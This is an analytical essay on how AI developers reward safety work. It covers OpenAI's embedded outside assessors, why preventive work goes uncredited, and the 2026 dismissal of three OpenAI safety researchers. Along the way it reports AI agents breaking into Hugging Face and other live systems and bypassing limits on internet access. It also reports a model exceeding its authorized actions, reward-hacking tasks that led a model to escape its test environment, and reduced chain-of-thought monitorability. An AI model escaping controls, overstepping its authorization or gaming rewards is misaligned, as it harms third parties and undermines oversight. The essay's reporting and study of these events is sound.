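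They identified three topics that had few or no papers and that companies were unlikely to gain stronger incentives to study. One was safety by design, which includes attempts to prove mathematically that a system will behave in certain ways. Another was model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to deceive or misbehave so that researchers can study the problem. The third was interactions between AI systems. Two years later, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated, then acknowledged a lack of "good approaches" for overseeing many agents that work together, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). So a topic can be important and still offer researchers few examples of careers built on it.

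The count doesn't show how many people worked on each topic. It includes only papers that appeared on a company's website or had a first author from the company, and each paper went into a single category. If a topic has no papers, nobody may have worked on it, or the company may have kept the work private. The study also left out the values of employees and leaders, which might lead a company to do more safety research than it would for commercial reasons alone.

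Since then, companies have published on some of the neglected topics. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint work with OpenAI on training models not to scheme and on how models behave when they detect that they are being tested. Joint papers like these can help an employee's career by adding to the public record and letting researchers at another organization see how the employee works.

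But a publication record can lose value. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in the subject "misguided". Someone who chose interpretability because it was easy to publish could find that fewer employers want that expertise.

Employers can sometimes learn about unpublished work through personal contacts. Many AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have friends or partners at frontier developers, and METR's founder and several of its researchers came from such companies. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for his team, told Transformer that it was much easier to consider someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. A former colleague can vouch for a careful security engineer without revealing any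 secrets. Outside offers therefore depend less on publication, but mainly for people with the right contacts.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Outside assessors could in principle help such an engineer, because they can examine work that a company won't publish. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessment is meant to validate its safety claims, guard against blind spots and increase transparency. In September 2026, Altman went further and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations.

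| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the systems meant to control them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training through rewards) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
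| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, without payment; no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

The assessors will see much that rival employers can't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible. Apollo will also get records of models' reasoning during training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but it agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable.

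Transluce's assessment is the most relevant to judging staff, because it will examine how good OpenAI's own safety tests are. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI will see the report before release, and a board committee on safety and security will receive the complete version. Managers could use the findings in performance reviews, although nothing in the announcement suggests that they will.

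Other employers will learn less from the report than OpenAI will, because OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Researchers who spent the year testing an unreleased model will get no public credit from it. An assessment could therefore improve a researcher's standing inside the company without improving their outside offers.

In autumn 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose the removals and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen all of it, so outsiders who have only the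 conclusions will find it harder still to judge whose work was good.

The restrictions on talking to employees matter even more for individual careers, because colleagues often know who first noticed a flaw or argued for a repair. Under its terms, which the blogger Zvi quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees who are not on the approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

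Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's Slack messages. These messages might be the best record of who gave a warning and when. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

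Even with full access, an assessor would mostly learn about the work of teams. Suppose five people have equal influence over a set of safety tests, and their abilities and luck vary as in the earlier example of the launch lead and the adviser. If one of them puts in an extra $10,000 worth of effort, outsiders' estimate of that person's ability rises by only about $900. Even if the assessment removed luck entirely, the figure would be only $2,000, because outsiders couldn't tell which of the five deserved the credit. A report that named the people responsible for the best tests would do more for their careers, but none of the four organizations has announced plans to publish one.

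The assessors also have little time. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI. The investigators acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo's head of research had complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If the report is accurate, Apollo's work will not affect the reputations of most of OpenAI's safety staff.

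GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published before OpenAI announced its terms, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Frequent reports would help when results are noisy. In the earlier example of a noisy job, with one result a year, employers' estimate of ability is typically off by about $8,900 after the first year. Four equally noisy results would reduce the error to about $7,100. This assumes that luck differs from one report to the next, which it may not if the same assessor repeats a mistake.

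Publishing too quickly could have drawbacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay protects users from attackers and could let the employee who fixes a problem share in the credit. But if assessors play down a problem in their report because the company has since fixed it, outsiders may not appreciate how valuable the fix was.

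Assessors may eventually try to hire the staff they meet. Organizations such as METR hire the same kinds of researcher as frontier developers, and after a few months inside a company they would know who does the best unpublished work. OpenAI's protocols include cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which might delay such moves. The assessors' independence is also a concern. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Zvi thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. Another employer would give less weight to praise from an organization that might want OpenAI's business.

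Some outside checks don't require assessors to work inside the company. According to MINT Research, researchers at Google DeepMind have described an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Staff can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so a company could base a bonus on the score with less risk that employees would game the test. The bonus still wouldn't reward work on dangers that the test leaves out.

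## Credit for prevention after the 2026 agent incidents

Managers can judge some safety work by test scores and outside assessments. For much preventive work, though, the only visible result is a year without an accident, and careless staff usually go a year without one too.

### What a quiet year reveals

Suppose careful safety staff have an accident in 1% of years and careless staff in 3%. A manager starts out thinking that a new team is equally likely to be careful or careless. After a quiet year, the chance that the team is careful is:

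*0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97) = 50.5%*

| Team's record | Chance that the team is careful |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
| One quiet year | 50.5% |
| Ten quiet years | 55% |
| 54 quiet years | 75% |
| One accident in the first year | 25% |

One accident lowers the manager's estimate by 25 points, and raising it by the same amount would take about 54 years without an accident. Employers give little weight to any noisy result, but here almost all the information comes from failures.

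A manager who judged safety teams by this record alone would give nearly all of them the same middling rating and mark down the few that had accidents. No team could earn a top rating by preventing accidents. The low ratings would often be unfair, since one in four teams that had an accident would have been careful.

The reward for taking care is tiny. Suppose an employee with a reputation for being careful earns $100,000 a year more than one with a reputation for being careless. If a careless employee takes care for a year, the chance of an accident falls by two percentage points, and the employee's expected pay rises by about $510. If an accident would cost the company $100 million, the same care saves the company $2 million on average.

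Avoiding blame can raise an employee's pay more than taking care does. If the same employee could convince the manager that any accident was somebody else's fault, expected pay would rise by about $750. A good excuse covers all of a careless employee's accidents, including the third that proper care would not prevent. To avoid blame, the employee might object in writing to every launch, collect signatures from other departments or move away from the riskiest systems. Objecting to every launch protects the employee but doesn't help the company decide which launches are dangerous.

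These figures assume that the manager sees only whether an accident happened. A manager who understands the work can learn much more by looking at how the team does it.

### Why repair crowds out prevention

Managers under pressure may not have time to look for preventive work. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain how companies full of capable people come to neglect prevention. They carried out more than a dozen case studies in industries including chemicals, oil, semiconductors and cars. The title came from an engineer at a car company.

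In their model, output depends on the hours that people work and on "capability", or how much each hour produces. Capability grows slowly as people remove the causes of defects, and it wears away if nobody maintains it. Four feedback loops connect them:

- **Work harder:** A manager who is missing a target presses staff to spend more hours on production, and output rises at once.
- **Work smarter:** The manager gives staff time to improve the process. Output rises later, after a few months for a simple machine or several years for something as complex as product development.
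- **Shortcuts:** Staff who have no more hours to give take them from maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once because capability takes time to decay.
- **Reinvestment:** Higher capability frees time for further improvement, and lower capability leaves less time for it, so an early move in either direction tends to continue.

Suppose a team spends 32 hours a week on production and eight on maintenance. If it moves the maintenance hours to production, output rises by 25% at first, but capability falls by 2% a month. At a review six months later, output is still 11% higher than before, and the manager looks good. After a year, output is slightly below where it began, and the team is too far behind to resume maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

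Managers often draw the wrong lesson from the early gains. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager who thinks staff are lazy demands more, and output rises by the equivalent of six hours per person per week. Two hours come from shorter breaks and less web browsing, and the other four come from improvement work that staff drop without the manager noticing. The manager concludes that the staff had been slacking and that pressure works. When output falls months later, the manager applies more pressure.

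Repairs get priority over prevention because they are harder to postpone. When chemical companies cut costs after the 1973 oil crisis, mechanics still had to fix whatever broke, so managers cut planned maintenance. More machines then broke down, which took more mechanics away from planned work. By 1991, Du Pont was spending 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, but its plants' uptime was 10–15% lower. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, staff had known for eight years how to fix a problem that wasted $1.5 million of butane a year. When they tried, the repair took two weeks and cost $5,000.

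The trap also affects careers. Repenning and Sterman argue that as a company comes to depend on emergency repairs, it promotes the people who rescue troubled projects, and these "war heroes" later promote others like themselves. A project leader who had delivered under pressure told them, "Frankly, that's how I got where I've gotten." They base this claim on interviews and don't compare the promotion rates of rescuers with those of people who prevent problems.

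An AI developer could neglect prevention for longer than a factory could before noticing the problem. Pumps fail often enough for a plant manager to notice that maintenance is slipping. If even careless safety staff have an accident in only 3% of years, a company could cut prevention and still appear successful for decades.

### Voters who reward relief

Something similar happens in politics, where better data exist. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward the president's party for spending on natural disasters, using county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. For each county, they added up federal spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control, over the three years before each election. They adjusted for disaster damage, the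 party's previous result, lasting differences between counties and national swings.

| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending per year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Effect on the vote for the president's party | About 0.8 points more when spending rises from $1 to $10 per person | None detected |
| Effect on later disaster damage | None detected | About $15 less for each $1 spent |

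The estimate for preparedness is precise enough to rule out a reward nearly as large as the one for relief. The $15 figure is less certain, because it depends on an assumption about how quickly the benefits of preparedness fade. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents $7.37 of damage within one election cycle, and they use that assumption to reach $15. They also note that governments probably pay for the most urgent projects first, so an extra dollar would save less than the average one.

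Voters rewarded only relief paid to individuals, while relief for whole communities, such as money to clear debris, had no detectable effect on votes. Almost all preparedness spending also went to communities, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness that benefited them personally. The same distinction could matter in performance reviews. A product team knows whom to thank when an engineer restores its broken service, but an engineer who makes every team's servers a little safer may get no grateful comments.

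In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the idea that voters are indifferent to prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. The sample wasn't random, and people may express more support for prevention in a survey than they show when voting. But ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may want to reward prevention but seldom hear about it, whereas relief follows an event in the news.

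Another explanation is that voters can't tell why a politician wants to spend money on prevention. Gailmard and Patty (2019) model this in *Preventing Prevention*. Fully rational voters in their model know that the government spends too little on prevention, but would still punish a politician who spent more.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy for an AI developer. If managers don't value prevention, the company has to change what it rewards. If they value it but don't know who did it, better records would help. If they suspect that a safety team asking for more staff just wants to grow, they also need independent evidence of the danger.

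### The response to the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. This was the most serious of several hacks described in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

In August, OpenAI then announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, an agent bypassed limits on its internet access, and the company said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized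 to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The pauses were mostly repair, since OpenAI made them after its agents had misbehaved, whereas shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was prevention. The people who tested the model can point to a specific finding and the decision that followed, which is much better evidence for a promotion than an uneventful year. But OpenAI made this decision two months after a very public accident, and nobody outside the company can know whether the same test result would have stopped a launch in the spring.

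Before the incidents, Anthropic had already decided to move staff into security and related work. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team began directing a company-wide effort in early April. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

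Anthropic published this account on 31 August, after both its own models and OpenAI's had broken into real systems. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move as a response to the incidents. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* correctly described it as part of an earlier security push. After an accident, people can easily mistake earlier prevention for repair, and those who acted early may lose credit for their foresight.

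The April move is the best evidence from 2026 that preventive work gained standing, because a frontier developer prioritized it over new products before any public accident forced it to. The criteria for finishing also gave the engineers a definite result to report. But the move was temporary, so it doesn't show that security became a better long-term career. Most of the engineers would soon return to jobs where managers could see their results more easily.

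The engineers' work also didn't prevent Anthropic's own incidents. On 30 July, the company reported three cases in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests run in an outside organization's environment. Anthropic wrote that its internal security hadn't contributed to them and that the spring effort had overlooked such tests. A rating committee that noticed only the April effort and the July report could wrongly mark down engineers whose part had worked.

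Anthropic had meanwhile run into something like the capability trap in training its models. By spring it was producing practice tasks faster than its staff could check them. Some tasks let a model earn rewards by cheating, which the company had found could make models behave badly elsewhere. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt the checking system and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for repair. Anthropic accepted slower progress at first for better results later, a choice Repenning and Sterman found companies rarely make.

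Public attention to prevention may not last. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. Healy and Malhotra report that by mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second survey counted only one priority per person, which exaggerates the drop, but the drop is too large for this difference to explain all of it.

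None of this shows that safety staff got better ratings, higher pay or faster promotion. Anthropic's post covers none of these, and there don't appear to be public reports that either company changed them after the incidents. The companies may have made such changes privately. They may also have rewarded the people who worked through the emergency, as the war hero account predicts, but not those who had warned of it.

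### Near misses, audits and drills

Companies can judge preventive work by near misses instead of waiting for accidents. Suppose that careful staff have a near miss in 20% of years and careless staff in 60%, and that there are 20 near misses for every accident. One year without a near miss then raises the chance that staff are careful from 50% to 67%, and five such years raise it to 97%. Five years without an accident would raise it only to 52.5%.

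This works only if staff report their near misses. If careless staff report a third of theirs, they too will report one in 20% of years, and the two records will look the same. A manager who lowers ratings for near misses gives people a reason to hide them. At one company that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone concealed known defects and hoped that somebody else's would come to light first. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the lessons of past industrial disasters to AI and recommends critical self-evaluation after near misses. It also recommends that organizations reward "curmudgeons", meaning extremely critical thinkers.

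Audits depend less on people reporting their own mistakes. Anthropic checked its practice tasks and counted the faulty ones, a number its staff could cite in a performance review. Such counts can still be misleading. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in use for longer. If a manager had rated those reviewers by the number of warnings they cleared, the careless ones would have looked the most productive.

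A company can also estimate what would have happened without the preventive work. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that its monitoring or quality reviews had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This result is far better evidence of the checks' value than a year without incidents. But the experiment concentrated the faulty tasks, so it doesn't show how badly a model would have behaved if only some of them had got into its training.

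Drills let people see the results of neglect without suffering them. At Du Pont, a team turned its model of plant maintenance into the Manufacturing Game, in which employees ran a simulated plant. Players who cut planned maintenance saved money at first, but then breakdowns and costs rose. Players who invested in maintenance did worse at first and better later. Both patterns appeared within a few hours. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants.

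At BP's Lima refinery, which introduced the game in 1994, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Managers who had seen this happen in the game persisted, and the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. The game may not account for all of the improvement, because plants that chose to adopt it may have had better managers, and staff at Lima were also working under the threat of closure.

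AI developers can run drills on their own safeguards. Before an evaluation begins, Anthropic now asks outside testers to have a model try to escape its test environment, under close supervision and without internet access. Each failed escape is a little evidence that somebody built the environment well, and a company can collect hundreds in a year. These drills don't test escape routes that the model never tried.

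Publicity can also help preventive work get credit. In the late 1990s, the US disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for a well-publicized preparedness programme called Project Impact. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who then held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research by Michael Bechtel and Mannino, who found that people's policy preferences shifted once they learned how much preparedness saves.

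Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a corporate version of this approach. It lists some of the company's main safety and security goals in advance, so people can later check whether the company met them. Many of the goals require several departments to work together, which makes it hard for any one employee to claim credit. Visible prevention can also attract too much effort. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airport security after the September 2001 attacks may be an example, because every passenger could see it.

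## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed them for pressing it on safety. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the dispute yet, so other safety staff have to decide how to behave without knowing who is right.

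### The researchers' work and the leak inquiry

All three had public records that another employer could check. Before they joined OpenAI, they worked on a paper about monitoring a model's chain of thought, with Korbak and Balesni as lead authors and Wang as a co-author. People can read the chain of thought, the notes a model writes while it reasons, to catch misbehaviour.

Much of their later work was harder for outsiders to see. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their open letter to the company's oversight bodies, describes it. Korbak studied why the chain of thought had become less informative in the newest models, and was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni tested models for misalignment and tried to get rival companies to agree on limits that would keep reasoning readable. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, structured arguments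 that a system is safe enough. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up.

The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times carried under the title *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Some of the dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

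| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies sign a petition for pacing, including 394 at OpenAI |
| August | Balesni and colleagues propose that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning; METR reports on the Hugging Face attack |
| 1 September | The news site The Information reports that OpenAI's Astra model reveals less of its thinking |
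| Later in September | OpenAI opens a leak inquiry, questions the three and others, and asks the three to unlock their personal phones |
| A week after the phone checks | OpenAI dismisses the three in simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. |
| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reports the dismissals |
| 8 October | The researchers publish their letter |
| 9 October | OpenAI publishes a statement defending its decision |
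| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats write to Altman |

Both sides wrote of dismissals "last week", so these probably took place between 28 September and 1 October.

The leak concerned a trade secret that was also a safety problem. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that Astra can pass information through some of its layers more than once before it writes anything down. This seems to make the model more capable, but it leaves less written reasoning for people to check. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor Astra's chain of thought. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told critics that the depth of Astra's computation was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. An outside expert can hardly advise on this risk without knowing something about the design, so a researcher who asks for advice risks disclosing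 a trade secret.

### The two accounts

OpenAI gave its account mainly in its statement of 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full, and in replies to reporters. The researchers gave theirs in the letter, in interviews and on X.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They violated clear policies more than once, and the breach of trust went beyond what their letter describes | Korbak blames his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models; Balesni says they put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests |
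| Was their contact with outsiders improper? | Signal, a private messaging app, wasn't an approved channel, though its use wasn't the only reason | Talking to METR was Korbak's job; Balesni had permission to consult the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt and removed company secrets first |
| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | The company had no problem with the access itself | This was the only reason OpenAI gave her; she had asked for the removal of her access and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |
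| Who leaked to The Information? | OpenAI hasn't publicly named the three as the source | None of them did, and the article damaged their own project |
| Did raising concerns play a part? | No | Yes |

Both sides say the dismissals followed an internal investigation. The Journal reports that security officers found disappearing messages turned on in some of the researchers' Signal chats with Greenblatt, and OpenAI hasn't denied that the use of Signal counted against them.

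Other claims rest on one side's word. OpenAI says there was a more serious breach but hasn't described it. Balesni says he had authorization, and Korbak said in a post on X, reported by KJZZ, that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Company records could probably confirm or refute much of this, but neither side appears to have published any.

The disappearing messages make it harder to establish the truth, because they delete evidence that could show an investigator the chats were harmless. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice", and they do protect secrets from anyone who steals a phone.

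Outsiders can't know why OpenAI's decision-makers dismissed the three researchers. It would help to know how the company treated other employees, since its investigators questioned more people than these three. The researchers' account would look much stronger if colleagues who had not spoken out used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, while OpenAI's account would look much stronger if it had also dismissed such colleagues for similar conduct.

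Wiblin thinks the reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though the meetings took place at the same time. This is suggestive, but the three worked closely together, so investigators looking into one leak could easily question all of them, find a different fault in each and finish on the same day. Both sides also have a motive to defend their version, since a company that had retaliated would not want to admit it, and a researcher known for leaking would struggle to find another job at a frontier developer.

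Balesni allows for a third explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as half hoping that the cause was a "badly executed investigation" by tired and suspicious people at the end of a hard summer. If so, OpenAI could sincerely believe that a breach occurred when none did.

More evidence may come out. The House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They set a deadline of 13 November, and no reply appears to be public. Their leader, Greg Casar, had already called the company's answer to an earlier letter insufficient (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Democrats will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's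 Tech Investigations Agenda*). California has also sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth ahead of safety (ITPro), and the case could make internal records public.

### Guessing which conduct OpenAI punished

Even if OpenAI is right that the three did something that would have gotten anyone fired, their colleagues can't see what it was. They know only that the three had talked to auditors, campaigned for readable reasoning and criticized the company in public, and that some of them had used Signal. A cautious employee will avoid all of these, even if OpenAI objected to only one. A punishment meant to stop careless handling of secrets can therefore also stop useful conversations.

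A colleague's suspicion could be quite reasonable. Suppose one thinks beforehand that there is a 20% chance that the company punishes outspoken safety staff. If it does, the chance of a triple dismissal like this in a given year is 10%. If it doesn't, the chance is 2%, because outspoken people sometimes break rules too. After the dismissals, the chance that the company punishes outspoken staff is:

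*(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 56%*

OpenAI's denial shouldn't change this figure much, because a company that had retaliated would also deny it. Specific evidence of a breach would change the figure, but privacy and the risk of a lawsuit give an employer good reason to withhold such evidence.

Even a weak suspicion can change behaviour. If an employee would lose $1 million in unvested shares on dismissal, one extra percentage point of dismissal risk costs them $10,000 on average. In the earlier example of a job with noisy results, beating expectations by $10,000 raised the next wage by only $2,000. A difficult conversation with an auditor would have to raise future pay by far more than that to justify the risk on career grounds. Staff may still have the conversation because they think it is right, but then the company is relying on their conscience.

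OpenAI may also have learned that explaining a dismissal can harm its reputation. It dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024, and he says it told him exactly which action he was dismissed for. thezvi thinks the explanation made the company look worse. A vague statement avoids this embarrassment but leaves the remaining staff to guess the reason for the dismissal.

thezvi argues that OpenAI needs to send costly or otherwise credible signals that advocating safety is at worst neutral for a career. Promoting a prominent internal critic would be one. An independent lawyer could also read the file and report whether the researchers' advocacy had played a part, without revealing what the breach was.

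With clear rules, employees would have to guess less about what is allowed. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. In October, Anthropic said its staff should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an equivalent rule, though its November agreements restrict which employees some of the embedded assessors can freely talk to.

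### Evidence of a chilling effect

The dismissals may have had a chilling effect, in which people stop doing something permitted because they fear punishment. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is plausible, but it is second-hand, and Korbak has a stake in the dispute. thezvi observed that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, known too little, or followed legal advice.

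However, OpenAI had tolerated a lot of criticism, which is some evidence that it did not dismiss the researchers to silence them. Not long before his dismissal, Korbak wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni said publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. He also posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal against opaque models in a Slack channel that included Pachocki. OpenAI then appointed Korbak to work with METR, although he had complained internally that METR might not get enough access.

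The pacing petition supports the same conclusion. In June 2024, only about a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Two years later, 394 people at OpenAI signed the petition. At most three of them were among the researchers OpenAI dismissed, so signing can't have been enough to get someone dismissed. But signing with hundreds of colleagues is safer than signing with a few, and asking the government to slow the whole industry challenges an employer less than accusing it of wrongdoing does.

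Employees may also be free to raise concerns without getting results. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Nothing suggests that OpenAI punished the two employees. Their next performance ratings would be a good test of whether the company rewards warnings that prove right, but those ratings aren't public.

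All the evidence of openness dates from before the dismissals, so it can't show whether they had a chilling effect. A better test would compare the months before and after October. If fewer employees criticize the company under their own names, use its internal reporting channels or write papers with outside groups, fear is a likely cause. Embedded assessors could ask staff directly whether they are afraid, although Wang worries that frightened employees won't tell them the truth.

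### What objecting cost other researchers

Aschenbrenner's case is the closest comparison. According to his account, which thezvi summarizes in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo criticizing OpenAI's security and shared it with the board after a major security incident. OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing it and later dismissed him for leaking information, which he says contained nothing confidential. He had also refused to sign an employee letter demanding that the board resign. This is one side of the story, as thezvi points out, but like the 2026 dispute, it involves an employee with safety concerns, an accusation of leaking and a disagreement about what the rules allowed.

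After his dismissal, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays about AI, and founded an investment fund of the same name that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. His success shows that an accusation of leaking needn't end a career, but few dismissed researchers could expect anything similar. It is also weak evidence about whether another frontier developer would have hired him, because he succeeded as a writer and investor.

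Others resigned. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, left with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Scripps News, he suggested that it had become difficult to ensure that the organization's principles guided its actions. The same week, Zoë Hitzig announced in The New York Times that she had resigned from OpenAI. She feared that advertising in ChatGPT would give the company a reason to manipulate users, who had told the chatbot about their health and relationships. Both reached a large audience, but little is public about the pay they gave up or how later employers regarded them.

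Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, warning that some researchers thought their products might wipe out humanity. Resigning gained him influence, at least for a while. Lawmakers took notice, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing soon afterwards, though the attack had already put them under pressure.

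It is too early to tell how the dismissals will affect the careers of Wang, Korbak and Balesni. They have lost their jobs, but they have also become much better known, and other safety organizations may not hold the dismissals against them. METR has since hired Greenblatt, who, according to Balesni, was named by OpenAI's investigators as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential. In the career-concerns model, these employers have their own evidence of a researcher's ability and honesty, so they give less weight to OpenAI's judgement.

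These cases are a poor guide to the usual consequences of objecting. People who resign publicly often have savings, a reputation or another plan. Someone who makes the same objection in a launch meeting gets no public attention, even if a manager then comes to see them as difficult. Resignations also don't show how the employer would have treated the person had they stayed.

### What whistleblower law covers

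The most relevant law is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that probably includes most staff who evaluate dangerous capabilities. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting certain information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

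The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act, for example by failing to publish a required safety framework, or that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

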